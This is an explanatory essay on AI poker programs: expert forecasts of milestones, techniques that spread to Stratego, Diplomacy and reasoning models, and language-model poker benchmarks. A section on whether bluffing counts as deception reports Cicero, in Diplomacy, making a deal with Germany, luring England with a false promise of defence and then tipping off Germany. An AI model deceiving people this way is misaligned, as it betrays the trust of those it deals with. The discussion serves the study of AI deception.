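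Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, regardless of the current year. If "hard but not impossible" always means about six years, the same habit will produce forecasts that look accurate in one survey and wrong in the next. His figures partly support this. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if people had stable beliefs about dates, and it would have moved six years if they always chose the same number of years.

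The answers on individual milestones also suggest that "five years" was a default answer. In Alexander's table, 16 of the 32 milestones have a median date of exactly 2027, five years after the survey. They include folding laundry, assembling any Lego set, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition and winning at poker. Thinking about each task separately probably would not have led to the same year so often.

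The habit of placing milestones a fixed number of years away does not fully explain the poker forecasts. Respondents put the milestone three years away in 2016 but five years away in 2022, after AI had already reached it. A fixed distance would have given 2025 in the second survey. Respondents who knew nothing about poker research, or who read the item literally, may have given a default answer. The ChatGPT comparison cannot distinguish between these two groups because it tests foresight rather than knowledge of past results.

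In 2016 the default answer seems to have been ten years, which was the median for 15 of the 32 milestones. The raw median for poker was three years, the shortest of all. This suggests that the people who answered the poker question knew something about the subject and weren't just giving a stock reply. Claudico had lost to professionals only a year earlier, but not by an overwhelming margin.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, a much larger one conducted in autumn 2023. The survey collected responses from 2,778 researchers, with about 250 estimates for each task. It again included the poker task, regardless of whether AI had already achieved it. Poker was not among the tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, so its pooled date was 2033 or earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, a period of heavy publicity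 for chatbots, the expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average.

### Poker among the other milestones

A single correct forecast could be luck, so the poker result is more informative alongside the rest of the 2016 survey. Levermore checked all 32 milestones in February 2023, using the medians from people who had named years. He judged that AI had met 10 of them, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9.

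Getting the total right is not the same as knowing which milestones would come first. To measure both, Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 90% forecast of something that happens adds 0.01 to the sum, and a 90% forecast of something that doesn't adds 0.81. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

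The experts scored 0.21 in the version of Levermore's article on AI Impacts' main site and 0.19 in the version on its blog. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29. Randomly swapping the forecasts between milestones gave 0.31. Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well at predicting both the overall pace of progress and which areas would move fastest.

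The second conclusion is weakly supported. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28% chance and scored about 0.22, since 10 were met. The experts improved on that flat guess by only 0.01 to 0.03. Levermore's method may understate their accuracy a little, because he rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about, but there is little sign that the experts could tell which milestones were more likely to be met.

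Angry Birds was the experts' clearest miss. The milestone was to play new levels of the video game, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, better than the best humans. Grace's pooled results put it 3 years away, slightly before poker. The raw medians were 4 years for a 50% chance and 6 years for 90%. Zhang and colleagues found it still unmet in 2022, and Alexander reported the same in June 2023. Levermore's rounding treats the forecast as 50%, which gives the experts a penalty of 0.25. Linear interpolation between the medians would give about 80% by his cut-off, and a penalty of 0.64.

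The comparison with poker shows how much such forecasts depend on what labs choose to work on. Facebook and Carnegie Mellon put experienced researchers on six-player poker, while the annual Angry Birds competition mostly attracted academic groups with less computing power. Zhang and colleagues note that the task may have been feasible all along for a large lab that made the effort, in which case the forecast could have been right under the survey's own definition. The competition's organisers, however, suspected that deep learning was poorly suited to the game. No large lab had made a serious attempt, so nobody could settle the question.

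Poker was also unrepresentative of the survey's game forecasts. The survey had seven game milestones, covering poker, Go, StarCraft, Angry Birds, random computer games and two versions of Atari, and Levermore counts only poker as met. He found that AI had generally progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Graders sometimes disagree on whether a milestone has been met. Zhang and colleagues credit DeepMind's Agent57 with meeting the harder Atari milestone in 2020, while Levermore and Alexander leave open whether it was met. Using a cut-off of January 2022 and their own pooling method, Zhang and colleagues found that the 2016 answers implied about 3.9 milestones would be met by then. They counted two, Atari and poker, which was not a significant shortfall because the plausible range was 1 to 7.

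These tallies also stop too early to test the longer forecasts, some of which have proved inaccurate. The 2016 respondents' pooled forecast was that AI would routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals by about 2059, but by 2026 AI was already solving famous open problems.

Even more accurate milestone forecasts might not have helped much with the survey's main question, which was when human-level AI would arrive. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when researchers expected the milestones and when they expected human-level AI.

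## What carried over from poker to other games, negotiation and language models

When Pluribus appeared in 2019, its makers said its techniques would be useful beyond poker. In Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*, Sandholm says beating five opponents at once opens up new ways to solve many kinds of real-world problems. Scientific American listed cybersecurity, financial trading, business negotiations and price setting as possible uses. Sandholm also suggested that candidates in a crowded presidential primary could use such a program to divide their advertising money.

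Whether he was right depends on what was supposed to carry over: the code, the method of combining self-play with search, or only the lesson that a computer can work out what people regard as a human talent, such as bluffing. The method has carried over best so far, though researchers had to change it substantially for each new kind of game.

### The code

Sandholm's two companies apply his laboratory's code to different fields. Strategic Machine uses it for poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot uses it for defence and intelligence. Carnegie Mellon and Facebook wrote some poker-specific code together for Pluribus. According to Technology Networks, they agreed not to use that code for defence, but either could use it for anything else. Strategy Robot can therefore use the general tools behind Pluribus, but not the jointly written code.

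Very little is public about how well any of this works. Wired reported in January 2019 that Strategy Robot had a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. The contract predates Pluribus and shows that the army was interested, but not that the software helped. Neither company seems to have published a test like the poker matches, which measured the margin over human experts.

### ReBeL: search during training

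Pluribus searched while playing but not while learning, and it used four continuations to work around the difficulty of valuing positions when cards are hidden. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL, a program that replaces this workaround with a more general idea by redefining what counts as a position.

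A simple card game shows how a game with hidden information can be turned into one without it. Two players each get one card from a 52-card deck, but only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with every possible card, and the referee picks an action at random using the probabilities for the real card. Both players then update the probabilities of the cards each might hold. Neither player has private information, yet the game is strategically the same as one in which players see their own cards. A position consists of the public events so far plus 104 probabilities, one for each possible card in each player's hand.

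With positions defined this way, ReBeL can learn much like AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. It searches a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the values of the positions where the search stops. The values the search finds for the starting position become training data for the network. The game then jumps to one of the positions where the search stopped, and the process repeats.

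ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of Libratus's four opponents, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. This result is too noisy to show that ReBeL was stronger than Libratus, which won by 147. ReBeL's main advance was its generality. It used far less expert knowledge of poker, and Brown and colleagues prove that the method converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. The proof does not cover games with more players, so it does not fill the theoretical gap that Pluribus left.

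### Stratego: too much to hide

ReBeL still has to track a probability for every hand a player might hold, which is manageable with hold'em's 1,326 pairs of private cards. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, say that having that many possibilities rules out the kind of search that worked in poker.

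An earlier program, DeepNash, used no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, though the best humans remained ahead.

Sokota and his co-authors brought search back in a form that needs less computation. Their program, Ataraxos, first learns by self-play. A second network then learns from those games, which record the true arrangements, to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples some of these arrangements, plays out its candidate moves under each one, and shifts its strategy towards the moves that did well. It makes this shift with the same update rule used in training, applied to a single decision.

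In 2025 Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained for a few thousand dollars, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. It won 15, lost one and drew four. If the 16 decisive games had been coin flips, it would have done at least that well about once in 4,000 tries. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer could adapt between them and the program could not, but that should have helped him. Visitors to that year's world championship then lost 38 of 40 games to it.

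Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to beat three leading players at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego. They also set new records for programs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. This is the best evidence that the general approach from poker works in other games, although it needed a different search method.

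Self-play may have carried over to other games better than search did. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play to train a program for an online war game with hidden territory, with rewards based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

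### Cicero and the need for human data

A program could assume that all of those opponents were trying to win. Diplomacy is harder because a player who can't persuade others to cooperate will usually lose. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The game has no dice, and promises aren't binding.

Self-play is a poor way to learn to cooperate with people, because copies of a program can settle on conventions that no human ally would understand. Cicero, which Brown and others at Meta (formerly Facebook) introduced in 2022 in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, therefore started from human games. It predicted what each player would probably do, given the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then improved on the predicted moves, with a penalty for straying too far from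 how people play. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games wrote messages to fit the planned moves, and filters removed those that made no sense or would have hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double their 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This is strong play against ordinary league players, but not comparable to beating Niemeijer or the poker professionals, and the paper's title claims only human-level play. Search carried over from poker to negotiation, but Cicero learned from human examples, which the poker programs did not need.

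### Is a bluff a deception?

Darren Elias, who lost to Pluribus, says in an article that Technology Networks republished that the program's major strength was mixing its strategies at random and doing so consistently, which humans also try to do but mostly can't. So bluffing, which many people think of as a human skill that depends on nerve and reading faces, turned out to be computable. Whether this is also a precedent for machines deceiving people is much more contested.

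The survey *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. It cites Pluribus as an example because the program made a large bet with a weak hand and got professionals to fold.

The objection is that an equilibrium bluff hardly fits this definition. Pluribus placed a randomised bet under rules that everyone at the table had accepted, and it made no statement that could be false. It also didn't target a particular opponent, since it worked out a strategy for every hand it could hold and assumed that the others played as it would. In the simple endgame where one bet in three is a bluff, the bluff works even on an opponent who knows that ratio exactly. She has no false belief, but she doesn't know whether this particular bet is a bluff.

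This seems right about equilibrium play in theory, but it doesn't fully answer the example. The professionals did not know Pluribus's ratios, and one who folded the better hand may well have believed something false. Nobody programmed Pluribus to bluff; it learned to because bluffing helped it win. Much of the worry about deceptive AI is that training a system only to win could have the same effect in other settings.

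Researchers who use these games differ on whether to list deception among poker's demands. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) names deception as a main demand of Werewolf, a party game in which hidden "werewolves" talk their way out of suspicion, but lists belief updating and risk for poker. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) includes deception among the things a hold'em program must handle.

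Cicero is a much better example for people who worry about deception, because it wrote messages to a particular person and predicted how that person would act. Park and his co-authors describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero let Germany know.

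Some facts about Cicero also support the other side. Its designers tried to make it largely honest by having it write messages that matched its planned moves, so it could make a promise sincerely and break it only because its plan changed. Diplomacy players also expect to be lied to. But a change of plan is a weak explanation for the North Sea case, since Cicero had made its deal with Germany first. Cicero is real evidence on whether AI systems will tell people false things to get what they were trained to get, a question for which Pluribus is mostly an analogy.

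### From poker search to reasoning models

Brown told Scientific American in 2019 that he was going to "close the books on poker". He has since said that the benefit of giving his poker programs time to search shaped the rest of his career. Claudico, the program that lost in 2015, had acted almost instantly, while its opponents stopped to think about hard decisions. When Brown added search, the improvement was so large that he at first suspected a bug. In a 2024 talk, he said that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand of poker helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

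He joined OpenAI in 2023 to look for a general version of this effect. He worked there on o1, the company's first reasoning model, released in 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

The search algorithm did not carry over from poker to reasoning models, but a guess about where to use computing power did. Libratus searched by using CFR to solve an exactly defined game, whereas a reasoning model produces more text. The 100,000-fold figure also applies to only one family of poker programs, and there was no guarantee of a similar result for language.

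In a small test of this idea in poker, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play the same opponent with and without reasoning. The model lost 575 mbb per hand without reasoning and 178 with it. The 5,000 hands with reasoning cost $1,915, about 13 times the cloud price of computing Pluribus's blueprint.

### How well language models play

Every general-purpose model in that benchmark lost heavily, including both versions of GPT-5.4. Each played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, with stacks of 200 big blinds, against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates equilibrium play and searches during each hand. In 2022 that program beat Slumbot, winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 194 mbb per hand. The language models received a text description of the hand and had no outside tools. AIVAT removed much of the effect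 of luck from the results.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 | 64 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 | 77 |
| Folding whenever possible | −646 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | 131 |

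The first three are too close to rank. The improvement since GPT-4, in under three years, is far too large to be noise. But the best of these models still lost more than three times the 50 mbb per hand that professionals consider a sizable edge.

Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. It also made strategic mistakes. When it faced a raise in the big blind, it raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The models seemed to choose the best action for the hand they held without accounting for how they would play the other hands they could have. Pluribus does make that calculation, which is why it is hard to read.

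GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit this kind of predictability as fully as it could. The figures in the table may therefore overstate how well the models play.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found three recurring flaws in language models: they relied on rules of thumb, got facts about the game wrong, and often acted against their own reasoning. Extra training made their reasoning sound more professional but did not make their play accurate enough. Letting the model call an external poker solver worked much better.

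Li and colleagues tried an approach in between, using software that labels the situation, looks up advice that expert players wrote for it, and limits the model to sensible options. With this help, the newer GPT-5.5 cut its loss to GTO Wizard AI from 132 ± 25 mbb per hand to 57 ± 21. The software runs no solver during play, but its developers drew on years of studying solver strategies, so much of the improvement comes from human and solver knowledge.

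Language models look better when they play each other. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform, held a televised-style tournament from February 2 to 4, 2026. Kelly (2026) announced it in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* as a test of calculated risk. Eight models played in the public bracket, but a full round-robin of ten models, with 20,000 duplicate hands per pair, gave more informative results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 came first, winning 466 mbb per hand, followed by o3 with 297 and Grok 4 with 271.

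GPT-5.2's margin is three times Libratus's against professionals, but its opponents were much weaker. Grok 4, for example, came third in this field, yet against GTO Wizard AI it did little better than a player who folds whenever possible. Game Arena also used stacks half as deep as those in the Libratus match, and it showed both players' cards after every hand to help the models adapt to each other. Rankings can also change with the measure used. In *Poker Arena*, a separate test of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but came only fifth on an average of nine poker skills.

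*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest ranking, which rates 28 models on poker matches played up to early October 2026. GPT-6 Astra came first, though its margin of error overlaps with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra's rating implies that it would beat GPT-5.2, February's winner, in about 61% of 100-hand matches. The models played only each other, and the ranking leaves out some of the latest, including Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

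GPT-5.5 appears to be the newest model with a published result against a specialised poker program, and it lost clearly. GPT-6 Astra rates only slightly higher, so it would probably lose too. Language models have gone from hopeless to roughly competent at poker, but there is no sign yet that thinking through each hand in words will let them match what Libratus did in 2017.

### Playing poker and programming it

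A language model could write a poker program and let the program play, but most of these tests rule that out. CFR is a short algorithm, and the pseudocode for Libratus and Pluribus is public. A model's losses to GTO Wizard AI therefore show little about how well it could do if it had a computer and some time to write and run such a program.

A student contest in November 2026 came closer to testing this. *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) describes a regional round in which students had 60 minutes to build a bot for a poker variant none of them had seen. The bots then played 10,000 simulated games against one another. AI tools could handle much of the coding, and the organisers wanted to see what students would choose to build when coding was no longer the hard part. Juliana Li, a Harvard student who competed, said a team could do pretty well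 without knowing the variant or how to play poker.

Building a competitive poker bot in 2017 took a research group and a supercomputer, so this is a striking change. But the bots competed only against each other, not against professionals or an established program. The students also made choices that a model working alone would have had to make.

A benchmark in another game suggests that an hour is not enough for a model working alone to write a strong bot. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave leading models one hour each to write a bot for the strategy game StarCraft. The best bots, written by GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written bots. StarCraft is far more complicated to program than heads-up poker, and people have refined those human-written bots over years, so a model might do considerably better at poker.
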